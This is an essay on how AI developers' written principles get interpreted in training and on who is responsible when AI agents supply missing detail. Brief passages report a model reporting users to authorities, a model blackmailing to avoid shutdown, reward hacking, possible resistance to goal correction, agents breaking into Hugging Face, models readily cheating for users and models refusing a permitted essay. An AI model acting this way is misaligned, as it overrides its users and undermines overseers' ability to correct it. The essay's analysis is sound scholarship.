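Many people help draft the principles used to train a model. At OpenAI, anyone in the company can propose changes to the Model Spec, dozens of people have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* lists several Claude models as contributors, alongside people inside and outside the company. Anthropic has also consulted about 1,000 US adults, who submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on them. Some proposals contradicted each other. The public chose the themes, but Anthropic's staff filtered out many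 of the conflicts and reworded the popular statements to suit the training method.

A developer's choice of annotators can also influence how a principle is interpreted. As Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful. OpenAI selected annotators partly by how often they agreed with its researchers.

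Later training steps can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. In the standard formula, the probability that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B is σ(*r*_A − *r*_B), where *r* is the reward model's score for a reply and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). Suppose 70% of annotators read a principle in a way that favours A and 30% in a way that favours B. The two scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The developer then trains the language model to earn a high score, minus a penalty with weight λ for drifting from its earlier behaviour. If the model used to give A and B equally often, at the optimum it gives A (0.7/0.3)^(1/λ) times as often as B, or about 4,800 times as often when λ = 0.1. Real training stops short of the optimum but pushes in this direction, and the minority's reading nearly disappears without anyone deciding it was wrong.

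### How annotators use their discretion

Buyl and colleagues measured how much annotators have to decide for themselves. They used two public datasets for safety training, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. Each entry has a request, two replies and a human annotator's choice between them. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label which reply, if either, was favoured by each of 21 principles from Anthropic's public exercise.

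The pairs of replies fall into three groups. In a *consensus*, at least one principle favours one reply and none favours the other, so the annotator should have nothing to decide. In a *conflict*, principles favour different replies, and the annotator's choice determines which principle takes priority. In *indifference*, no principle favours either reply, and the annotator can choose freely. Conflicts made up 15% to 20% of the pairs.

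Even when the principles agreed on which reply was better, human annotators chose the other one 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The annotators weren't working from these 21 principles, and in HH-RLHF Anthropic had told them to use their own intuitions. The consensus is also GPT-4o's reading of the principles, as the researchers acknowledge. When GPT-4o chose the replies instead, it departed from the consensus less than 1% of the time, but its choices were being compared with its own reading. The figures are better taken as a measure of how often two readers disagree about cases that look easy. In HH-RLHF that was more than a quarter of the time, which is often enough to worry anyone who expects written principles to settle the easy cases.

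The researchers ranked the principles by how often each was preferred when it conflicted with another. In the HH-RLHF annotators' choices, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty ranked near the top, and helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom. That order suits a dataset about avoiding harm, but it emerged from thousands of separate choices and nobody had written it down.

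The annotators' priorities also didn't reliably carry over to the finished models. Buyl and colleagues compared rankings of principles by the share of pairs they put in opposite orders. Two random rankings would differ on about 50% of pairs. A reward model built on Llama-3 8B, a small open model, differed from the HH-RLHF annotators on 14.3%. The language model trained with that reward model differed on 71.2%, slightly more than the 69.0% before training. Part of this gap may come from the test, in which a small model compared two replies instead of writing its own. Still, a developer who had carefully chosen and instructed the annotators couldn't assume that the model had learned the annotators' priorities.

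Adding principles may not leave annotators with less to decide. Buyl and colleagues expect that more principles would reduce indifference but increase conflict, and that more specific principles would do the opposite. The shop's page of rules similarly removed some errors and created others.

### What models do when principles conflict

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for cases where a specification doesn't settle what a model should do. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write requests in which the two values in a pair conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs. Some versions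 of each request lean towards one of the values, which makes the choice harder. The analysis covers more than 300,000 requests.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered them. Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the researchers measured disagreement by how much the scores varied. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 cases, and most of the models did in more than 70,000.

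Models from different companies might disagree simply because the companies want different things. So Zhang and colleagues also tested five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own Model Spec, which was then the only detailed public one. Three models from different companies decided by majority vote whether each answer complied.

| Requests (1,000 sampled from each group) | At least one OpenAI model failed | All five failed |
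|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| The twelve models disagree strongly | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI's five models disagree strongly | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The study's headline figure of 5 to 13 times more breaches refers to the last column. Strong disagreement among OpenAI's models raised the share of requests on which all five failed by a factor of 4.6. In a finer comparison, that share rose from 0.7% where the models disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most, a factor of more than 13.

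If a compliant answer is possible, at least one of five very different answers should comply. When all five fail, as in these cases, the Spec is more likely to be at fault. For example, under one principle models were to assume that users mean well, while others restricted dangerous information. A model could therefore violate the Spec whether it answered a researcher's risky question or refused.

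This inference is limited because an answer counted as a failure even if the judges found it only ambiguous, and the requests were written to be difficult. Even at the highest level of disagreement, at least one model complied in about 90% of cases, so most of these cases had an acceptable answer that some models missed.

The judge models also disagreed about how to apply the Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers, OpenAI's o3 35.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 judged this acceptable because the course contained no falsehoods, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that omitting well-established theories breached the requirement of factual accuracy. If a developer used either judge in training,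 that judge's interpretation would become the rule the model was trained to follow.

Agreement between models doesn't prove that their reading is right, either. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues count this as a breach, because the Spec called for models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. The Spec also called for accuracy, so the refusals could be defended. But if OpenAI intended such essays to be available, its models had all learned the same wrong reading, and a test for disagreement alone would have missed the error.

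### A reading that Anthropic had not written down

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers reported that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes tried, during testing, to report users to the authorities when it judged that they were doing something "egregiously immoral". Anthropic had not explicitly told the model to do this. He et al. connect the behaviour with a principle in the company's early constitution that favoured the response that was "less risky for humanity in the long run". A model could read this as a reason to act against one user for the sake of everyone else. They concede that it is hard to show that the principle caused the behaviour, but its wording allows this kind of behaviour.

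Their experiments suggest that broad readings are common. They turned 56 principles from Anthropic's earlier constitution into rules and asked five open models whether replies in real conversations from the WildChat dataset complied. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. When a narrow and a broad reading gave opposite answers, all five models tended towards the broad one, though not for every rule. A drafter who words a principle loosely and expects models to apply it cautiously may therefore find that they apply it broadly.

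### Rewriting the rule or prescribing how to read it

Legal systems deal with vague laws in two ways that He and colleagues adapted for AI. A legislature or agency can rewrite the law, and courts can follow agreed methods of interpretation, such as keeping to the literal words or looking to the law's purpose. The researchers wrote 12 such methods as instructions for models.

To test rewriting, they had a small model propose new wordings for the five rules on which the 12 methods disagreed most. One larger model then applied each version to 5,000 WildChat conversations under each of the 12 methods. They measured disagreement as entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of the 12 readings that give each answer. Entropy is 0 when all 12 agree, about 0.41 when one differs, and 1 when they split evenly between two answers.

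| Original rule, shortened | Rewritten rule, shortened | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 → 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, independence and property | Do not infringe on them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 → 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 → 0.033 |
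| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 → 0.016 |

Average entropy across the five rules fell by 87%, from 0.335 to 0.045. Before rewriting, the fourth rule produced about as much disagreement as if one reading in 12 had dissented in every conversation. After rewriting, the disagreement was equivalent to one reading dissenting in roughly one conversation in 12.

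Some of this agreement arises because the rewritten rules require less. Three of the five changed from a duty into a ban. A cake recipe does nothing to discourage torture, so readers may differ on whether it meets the original torture rule, but it plainly meets a rule against promoting torture. Most of the seven people who reviewed the chosen rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning. He et al. acknowledge a shift in the torture rule, although their discussion swaps the old and new wordings. If Anthropic wanted its models to speak up against cruelty, the clearer rule would be a misspecification, even though every reader would apply it in the same way. The researchers accept that consistent readings need not match the drafter's intention. They measured how far one model agreed with itself under different instructions, which may not predict how far people would agree.

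Prescribing a method of interpretation helped less reliably. He and colleagues kept five other rules unchanged, told the five open models to use one method at a time, and compared their answers with those given without instructions. The models disagreed the most, or nearly the most, when they had no prescribed method. Nearly any method helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

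Restricting the permitted methods can increase disagreement, although the paper suggests that in theory it can't. If 11 of 12 readings agree and the developer keeps only the dissenting one and one other, near-unanimity becomes an even split. The developer has to test which method works for which rule, and by choosing a method it also chooses results.

### Who supplies the missing terms?

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function with a contract. A seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Contracts have gaps because nobody can think of everything, drafting is expensive, and some conditions are hard to describe or verify. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately, expecting to renegotiate or to let a court decide later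 with better information. Reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard misspecification as routine and largely unavoidable.

Their main example resembles the warehouse robot. A robot that learned to carry boxes across an empty room knocks over a vase in its path, because its reward doesn't account for vases. A human worker whose contract covers only boxes would walk around the vase, because the contract has implied terms, some enforced by courts and others by social norms. The worker knows that breaking things may lead to being billed, fired or embarrassed.

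A fixed rule to protect vases wouldn't be enough. If the boxes hold equipment that injured people urgently need, the worker should probably break the vase, unless those people hold it sacred and believe that breaking it would harm their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that an AI system must be able to consult a community's norms, as a worker does, instead of relying on a fixed set.

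Language models have since come some way towards this. Because they have learned from a vast amount of human writing, a current model would very likely know that people don't want their vases broken. But it has no equivalent of a court. When two norms conflict, a worker and an employer can take their dispute to somebody who is independent of both, gives reasons and usually follows earlier decisions.

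No one fully plays the part for a model that judges play in interpreting law. Annotators record their choices but usually not their reasons, and users can correct a reading only in their own conversations. Judge models can give reasons, but He and colleagues find no equivalent in constitutional AI of appeal courts, binding precedent or records of what legislators meant. As Buyl and colleagues observe, legal precedents develop case by case, which leaves time for correction, while a deployed model can repeat a bad reading across millions of conversations.

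That leaves the developer to decide what an ambiguous principle means. OpenAI writes the Spec, approves it, trains the models on it and decides whether they have understood it. To help with the last task, Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, released tests of how well models follow the Spec. Anthropic calls its constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all its other guidance consistent with it. Each company therefore both writes its principles and interprets them. It can correct errors quickly, but an outsider who thinks it has misread them has nobody else to appeal to.

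### How the Model Spec and the constitution leave room for judgment

OpenAI's October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. In passages that Zvi quotes, the Spec warns against reading instructions only literally, which makes a model least useful in cases nobody anticipated, and against privately deciding what people "really" want, which replaces their judgment with the model's. The model may raise a consideration, such as that the user might later regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of the user's decision as the decision itself. OpenAI applies the same approach to its own instructions, including those in the Spec.

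In one of the new examples, a user asks the model to order chicken pad thai for under $20, and an old email shows that the user once told a restaurant about a severe peanut allergy. The model should find a restaurant and then ask whether to add a note about the allergy. Ignoring the email would be wrong, and so would passing on the medical information without asking. Zvi finds the case odd, since pad thai normally comes with peanuts and few people with that allergy would order it. The example still gives the model a definite answer to a question that the words "use context" leave open.

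Anthropic relies more on explanation. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes a document that sets out the company's intentions and the reasons behind them at length. This provides some of what He and colleagues had found missing, since a reader who knows why a principle exists is more likely to apply it correctly in a new case. Anthropic also writes primarily for Claude, while OpenAI writes primarily for people, including its employees, users and policymakers. Zvi thinks that the Spec is still a set of rules for action, while the constitution emphasises character and virtue, and that the October revision widened the difference.

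### Judgment, detailed rules and the drafter's responsibility

The argument for judgment is that no list of rules covers every case, and detailed rules can do damage where they don't apply. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example from economics, in which a school that pays teachers according to test results gets more test practice and less creative problem-solving. It may be better to leave out something easy to measure than to let it crowd out something important. Rules can also become outdated. OpenAI used to advise its models to show their work before answering a difficult calculation, but newer models learned to do this without the rule.

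OpenAI had itself presented much of the opposing argument in March 2026, seven months before it removed most of its style rules. It argued that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make between values, and that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate what a model should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions. OpenAI also expected ambiguity to have worse consequences as models grow more capable and act more independently. The two positions are compatible, since the October revision kept the firm limits and removed rules mainly where preferences vary from user to user.

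Stating values more explicitly isn't always enough to guide a model's judgment. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to rank 16 values, then put each model's own ranking into its instructions before presenting it with moral dilemmas. The models' choices didn't reliably move closer to their rankings, and the Claude models' choices moved further away. The study tested prompting rather than training, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's approach fails. But drafters who rely on stated values need to check the model's behaviour as well as the text.

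The choice between rules and judgment also affects what the drafter has to answer for. A drafter who writes a detailed rule has chosen the outcome in advance. If a model follows the rule and someone is harmed, a critic can point to the line that required the action and ask why the drafter didn't foresee the case. Optum was in this position once researchers had traced the fault to the choice of cost.

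A drafter who leaves room for judgment hasn't chosen each outcome but has chosen who or what will. It should then answer for the annotators and judge models it used, for how it tested their readings, and for how quickly it corrected the bad ones. "We never wrote that" is a weak defence for the developer of a model that reports its users, because anyone who trains on a phrase as broad as "less risky for humanity" can expect some surprising readings. It has become weaker since Zhang, He and their colleagues showed how to find many of the disputed cases in advance, by comparing how models answer or judge large sets of test cases. (How far a system's own choice of reading reduces anyone's blame is a separate question.)

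Where a model's behaviour and its written principles differ, the drafter can change either one. When training teaches a model the wrong behaviour, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and fixes it by adjusting the behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec is sometimes right, because the rule may have been the mistake, but a company could also change it so that behaviour that broke the old rule counts as intended. OpenAI publishes dated versions of the Spec, so an injured user can check which text was in force on a given day. The Spec doesn't record how annotators and judge models interpreted that text during training. Without knowing this, the user can't tell whether the model misread the principle or learned exactly what its trainers rewarded.

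## Who is responsible when the system supplies the missing detail itself?

Annotators and judge models often decide what parts of an objective mean before anyone uses the finished system. Agents decide what other parts mean while they work, using facts that nobody had when the objective was written. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) give an example in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*. Nate and Kate each much prefer a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations to a mediocre one that does, and each has an even chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate would take the chance, while Kate would book the mediocre one. If either asks an AI assistant to arrange dinner, the request leaves out the attitude to risk that determines which restaurant to choose, so the assistant has to supply one.

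Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two designs. A "proxy" copies its user's attitude to risk, while an "off-the-shelf tool" uses one that the developer has set or tightly limited. If Kate's assistant takes a chance on the fashionable restaurant and she goes hungry, a proxy has got her attitude to risk wrong, whereas a tool has applied its developer's choice to her. In both designs, the missing detail is supposed to come from a person. The argument for a responsibility gap is that a system may instead work out something that neither its developer nor its user chose, expected or could have prevented.

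### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name, and Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied it to weapons. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and could have known the facts that mattered.
2. The designers of a learning system lack this control and knowledge over what the system works out for itself.
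3. The people who use the system lack them too.
4. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
5. So when harm comes from something the system worked out for itself, nobody deserves blame for it.

Matthias draws the first premise from how people already treat machines. An operating manual, written or implied, sets out what a device will do, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down their house with a working candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

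A learning machine has no such fixed list. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that adjusts its walk to improve its performance. It learns that galloping saves its battery, gallops around the flat and injures a small child. Neither the manufacturer, who built the dog to improve its own walk, nor the child's parents, who switched it on, specified galloping.

To support the second premise, Matthias describes how programmers have gradually lost control. Someone who writes a program line by line can find and fix any error in it, but someone who trains a neural network can only test it from the outside. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes to improve. A manufacturer of self-adjusting lifts might be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but not that the lifts will never strand an executive before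 an important meeting.

Unlike these machines, most current language models keep the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, while people use them. A developer can therefore test the same model that its customers will use. But the model's behaviour also depends on the files, web pages and messages it encounters, and no test can cover them all. For these systems, the second premise depends more on the limits of what developers can foresee than on the program changing after sale.

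Sparrow supports the third and fourth premises by ruling out those who might be responsible. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned or misread its orders. The programmers deserve blame if they were negligent, but not if they had warned the army that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, or if the aircraft has learned so much from experience that its decisions no longer reflect their work. In the latter case, Sparrow compares them to parents whose children have left their care.

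The commanding officer accepted a risk, like an officer who orders artillery fire knowing that some shells may land off target. But shells don't choose their targets, and Sparrow argues that the more an aircraft chooses its own, the less fair it is to blame the officer. He then considers blaming the aircraft. Blame makes sense only where punishment does, and punishment has to cause suffering that we would regret inflicting on an innocent party. An army could dock the aircraft's wages or dismantle it, but neither would count as punishment. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but not mature enough to answer for what they do.

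Matthias thinks society won't give up learning machines, so morality and law will have to deal with the responsibility gap. Sparrow argues that armies shouldn't deploy autonomous weapons, because a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it.

Matthias concedes in a footnote that even if the lift manufacturer isn't responsible for stranding the executive, it may be responsible for selling lifts of that type without properly advertising the dangers. People can deserve blame for taking or hiding a risk even if they don't deserve it for what the machine did in a particular case. Most replies to Matthias's argument use this distinction in some form.

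### Supervisors, instruments and blank cheques

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) sorts the debate into fatalists, who think nothing can close the gap, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it, with constructive proposals in between. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, is near the deflationist end, at least for the machines in use when he wrote.

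Nyholm argues that unpredictability alone doesn't excuse anyone. A person who switches on a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm, knowing that they can't predict or control it, is an obvious person to blame for the damage. He thinks a responsibility gap could arise only if the machine were acting independently, and that self-driving cars and military robots are not. A self-driving car pursues goals and follows traffic rules, but a passenger chooses the destination, and somebody can stop the car or update its software. Nyholm compares it to a small child raking leaves at a parent's request while the parent watches. The child does most of the raking, but the two are acting together and the parent is in charge. Similarly, if an adult supervises a child who holds the gun in a bank robbery, we blame the adult.

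To identify the responsible human, Nyholm asks who supervises the system, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who understands roughly how it works. In 2016 one of Google's test cars hit a bus, and Google accepted "some responsibility". The same year a man died in a Tesla on autopilot, and the company said its customer was "always in control and responsible". Both answers can make sense on Nyholm's account, since engineers supervised the Google car and Tesla expected the driver to supervise its car.

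Nyholm is less definite about who is responsible for a privately owned car that its manufacturer monitors and updates. He says the traveller sets the end and the company determines the means, but he leaves open how responsibility is divided between them. An AI agent carrying out a user's task is much like this car, so the developer seems primarily responsible for means that the user neither chose nor knew about.

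Nyholm also accepts that a real gap in responsibility could appear if people lost control of a system altogether. Matthias and Sparrow expected supervision to fail much sooner. Requiring a pathologist to check every diagnosis would defeat the purpose of a cancer-detecting machine built for places without pathologists, and combat may become too fast for anyone to approve each shot. A milder version of the problem arises with office software, where a user who leaves a coding agent running overnight could stop it only by staying awake. Nyholm's answer is therefore most convincing for systems that somebody is watching.

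Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that such systems act under supervision but denies that they act *together* with people, because they lack the abilities that joint action requires. He regards them as instruments, like animals that people use. This view has little effect on which human is responsible, but it rules out the excuse that a machine partner shares the blame.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that Sparrow's commander did have control, because the commander could have chosen not to activate the weapon. That is true of the decision to take the risk. But suppose two officers take the same reasonable risk and only one of the aircraft kills prisoners. Both chose to activate the weapon, so that choice can't explain why one should deserve more blame than the other. Nyholm reports that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin raise a similar worry about self-driving cars and conclude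 that everyone who uses them should share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance. This would compensate the injured, though many people would still want someone to be punished.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility for whatever the robots do, a commitment they call a "blank check". This partly meets Sparrow's concern about fairness, since the person has agreed to the arrangement. It makes that person accountable, but they may still not be blameworthy, because accepting responsibility in advance doesn't mean they acted carelessly.

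### Five layers of human intent

In an October 2026 article in PNAS, Hilbert argues that it is a mistake to look for a single culprit, because anything an AI system produces combines the intentions of several people. He arranges their decisions in five layers.

| Layer | What people decide there | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | What training rewards | Investors and the developer |
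| 1. Training and alignment | The data, the design and the human feedback | The developer |
| 2. Deployment | The audience, the standing instructions and the safeguards | The deployer |
| 3. Use | The immediate request | The user |
| 4. Duty of care | Whether to watch, correct or stop the system afterwards | Operators and users |

Hilbert grades each party's responsibility by how specific its intention was and by what it could foresee. He borrows a scale from criminal law that descends from purpose through knowledge and recklessness to negligence. Someone who makes a die with only one face knows how it will land, while someone who makes a fair six-sided die chooses the range of results but none of the rolls. A language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. Its developer chose the process that makes some words likelier than others, but not the words that a given user receives.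 For Hilbert, this reduces the developer's responsibility for the particular words without removing its responsibility for the process.

This is a good answer to the second premise, because it requires designers to foresee kinds of result instead of single results. But it depends heavily on how broadly one describes the kind, since a broader description makes a harm easier to foresee. Hilbert supposes that rolling the same number five times in a row would cause damage, and gives the chance as 0.01%. That is about right for five sixes (1 in 7,776), but his example allows any number, so the chance is six times higher (1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%).

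Hardly anyone would have predicted that the robot dog would gallop to save its battery, but anyone could predict that a robot moving around a flat by itself might run into a child. Matthias focuses on the particular behaviour and finds nobody to blame. Hilbert asks only whether the *category* of harm was a foreseeable risk, so the manufacturer would be responsible.

Hilbert's approach seems better here, but it goes too far if the category of harm is too broad. Developers can always foresee that an agent "might do something harmful", so using that category would make them responsible for every harm their agents cause. A category is more useful when it is narrow enough for a developer to identify a precaution. For "running into people indoors", one precaution is a speed limit, which the manufacturer could have set without knowing anything about galloping.

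### Does it pay to be vague?

If more specific intentions bring more responsibility, people have a reason to keep their instructions vague. Suppose one debt collector tells an AI agent to send forged court summonses, and another tells a similar agent to get the debts paid by Friday, whatever it takes. Both agents forge summonses. The first collector intended the forgery, while the second can say that the agent thought of it.

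Hilbert replies that whoever gives a vague instruction is responsible for what they knew or should have known. The second collector therefore doesn't escape responsibility altogether, since "whatever it takes" obviously invites rule-breaking. But Hilbert ranks negligence lowest on his scale and purpose highest, so giving a vague instruction may still reduce the collector's responsibility.

Experiments suggest that people use such an opportunity. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed participants ten die rolls and had them report the results. Participants earned one US cent per point reported, so reporting all sixes would earn 60 cents, while reporting these rolls honestly earned 35. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or delegated the reporting to a simple program in one of three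 ways.

| Who or what reported | What the participant had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Report each roll | 95% |
| A program following rules | Say what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| A program trained on examples | Pick one of three sets of example reports | about 50% |
| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

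In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were very similar. To cheat with rules, participants had to write something like "if the die shows 2, report 6", whereas with the dial they could ask for more money without mentioning a lie.

The bottom figure needs some care because the dial had seven positions, and Köbis and colleagues counted only the one at the "accuracy" end as honest. People who set it at random would have appeared honest about 14% of the time, and some participants may have left it near the middle without much thought. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. About half of the participants chose to delegate, whichever method they were offered, although the researchers had expected the vaguer methods to attract more.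 Participants seem to have taken advantage of vagueness when it was available, but they didn't seem to seek it out.

Instructions in ordinary language had a weaker effect. When 390 people wrote their own instructions for a human or a machine, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, which is close to the rate for explicit rules. There was no evidence in this task that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. People may therefore be most tempted to cheat when a menu or dial makes vague instructions normal. If so, the design of the menu is also a cause of the cheating, and Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know what the machine would do.

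The language models also complied more often than people did. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. Three of the four models complied with 98% of such requests in the die task, and the fourth with 79%. These models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and their successors may behave differently. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, reduced cheating more than a reminder that dishonesty violates "fairness and integrity". A human assistant who refuses is a safeguard against a bad employer. A developer who supplies an assistant that rarely refuses removes that safeguard and should answer for doing so, alongside the person who wanted the cheating.

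Hilbert's "should have known" standard works well in the die task, because lying was the only way to raise the payment and anyone who turned the dial to "maximize profit" could see that. It is harder to apply to a company that tells an agent to increase sales, since most ways of doing so are honest. A court or regulator would have to ask what else the company knew, such as whether the agent had misled customers before. It would also have to ask whether a few more words in the instruction would have ruled out the harm. The experiments also weaken the case for a responsibility gap. Matthias and Sparrow had in mind people who couldn't control their machines, but someone who avoids specifying a method so as not to be responsible for it has given up control on purpose.

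### Can a system replace its own objective?

In Hilbert's account, human responsibility would end only if a system rewrote its own objective function and replaced its goals with ones that didn't derive from anything a person had given it. He says no existing system can do this. Even when one AI model scores another during training, people have set the scoring model's task.

Hilbert argues that when AI systems pursue things nobody wanted, as happens in reward hacking and goal misgeneralization, the behaviour still comes from human decisions interacting with the training environment. One of his examples is a language model that uses blackmail to avoid being shut down. Nobody asked for blackmail, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Hilbert concludes that whoever specified the goal is more responsible for the result.

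His claim holds in a narrow sense, because the system hasn't rewritten the objective people specified, whatever it now pursues. But "more responsible" seems inconsistent with his own scale, on which a surprising result should bring less responsibility than an expected one. The conclusion holds only if the developer should have known that the goal might lead to this kind of result.

Matthias describes genetic programming, which comes closer to Hilbert's exception. A computer generates many programs, keeps the ones that perform best and recombines them, so no person writes the finished program. Matthias calls the result "a machine that programs itself". People still decide what counts as performing best, so the machine rewrites its methods but not its objective.

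Hilbert also points to arguments that a future superintelligent system would resist replacing its goals, because keeping a goal helps the system achieve it. This offers limited reassurance, since the system would also protect a goal that its developer had got wrong, and might resist anyone who tried to correct it. The goal would still have come from people, but they might no longer control it.

Hilbert's claim may survive such cases too easily. People build and train every AI system, so almost any goal it acquires will derive from human input somehow. Matthias denied that these people could foresee and control the result, not that they contributed to it, and their contribution doesn't prove that they could. Hilbert's answer is stronger where he asks what each party should have known. Reward hacking, for instance, is now well known, so a developer that doesn't test for it can hardly call it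 unforeseeable.

### Dog owners, ships and systems without owners

Dog owners are often responsible for bites they neither ordered nor expected. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, to treat AI systems similarly. They take their categories from medieval English law on animals and ask how dangerous a system is and whether anyone can be held accountable for it.

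| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and altered |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: software that helps prioritise emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched in 2024 to advise businesses, is an example of the lower-risk systems that the Harvard proposal compares to Pomeranians. It told businesses that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had written these answers, but under the proposal the city would still have to correct them and compensate anyone they harmed. High-risk agents, which the proposal compares to pit bulls, would need closer regulation. Weinstock would have them carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owner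 and state what they have permission to do, and the group wants regulators to keep ownerless ones away from anything dangerous.

The comparison doesn't refute the argument for a gap so much as avoid its first premise. An owner can have a duty to pay without deserving blame, so a victim needn't prove that the owner could have foreseen the bite. That makes it particularly suitable for details that a system supplies by itself. It is less helpful about which company counts as the owner, because one firm may have trained the system and another may be using it. (How the law divides liability between them is a separate matter.)

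By the group's own criteria, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were more like a pit bull that had escaped its yard than a wolf, because everyone knew whose agents they were once OpenAI had been identified. The magazine nevertheless presents the break-in as an early version of the wolf scenario.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, are mainly concerned with AI agents that have no identifiable owner. They imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there is nobody to sue. A rule that every agent must have an owner wouldn't help, because owners can die or hide behind anonymous companies.

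Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or unknown, a court can arrest the ship itself, and sell it to pay the claim if nobody comes forward. Courts do this because a ship is easier to find than its owner, not because they think ships are conscious. In the same way, a court could seize an AI agent's money, shut down its software or cancel its registration. Leibo and colleagues treat legal personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can separate, so a system could be subject to sanctions without having the right to vote.

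Sparrow's fourth premise requires punishment to cause real suffering. Leibo and colleagues answer it by giving sanctions other purposes: deterring other agents, taking faulty ones out of service and correcting those that can be corrected. None of these requires the system to feel anything. They add that punishing a machine may satisfy people's need for justice. That seems doubtful if Sparrow is right, since a bereaved family may take little comfort from the loss of a software licence.

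The scheme also faces a practical difficulty, because a sanctioned agent could copy itself and return under a new name. Software has no natural equivalent of the human body, which ties a person to one identity, so registrars would have to create identities that agents can't shed.

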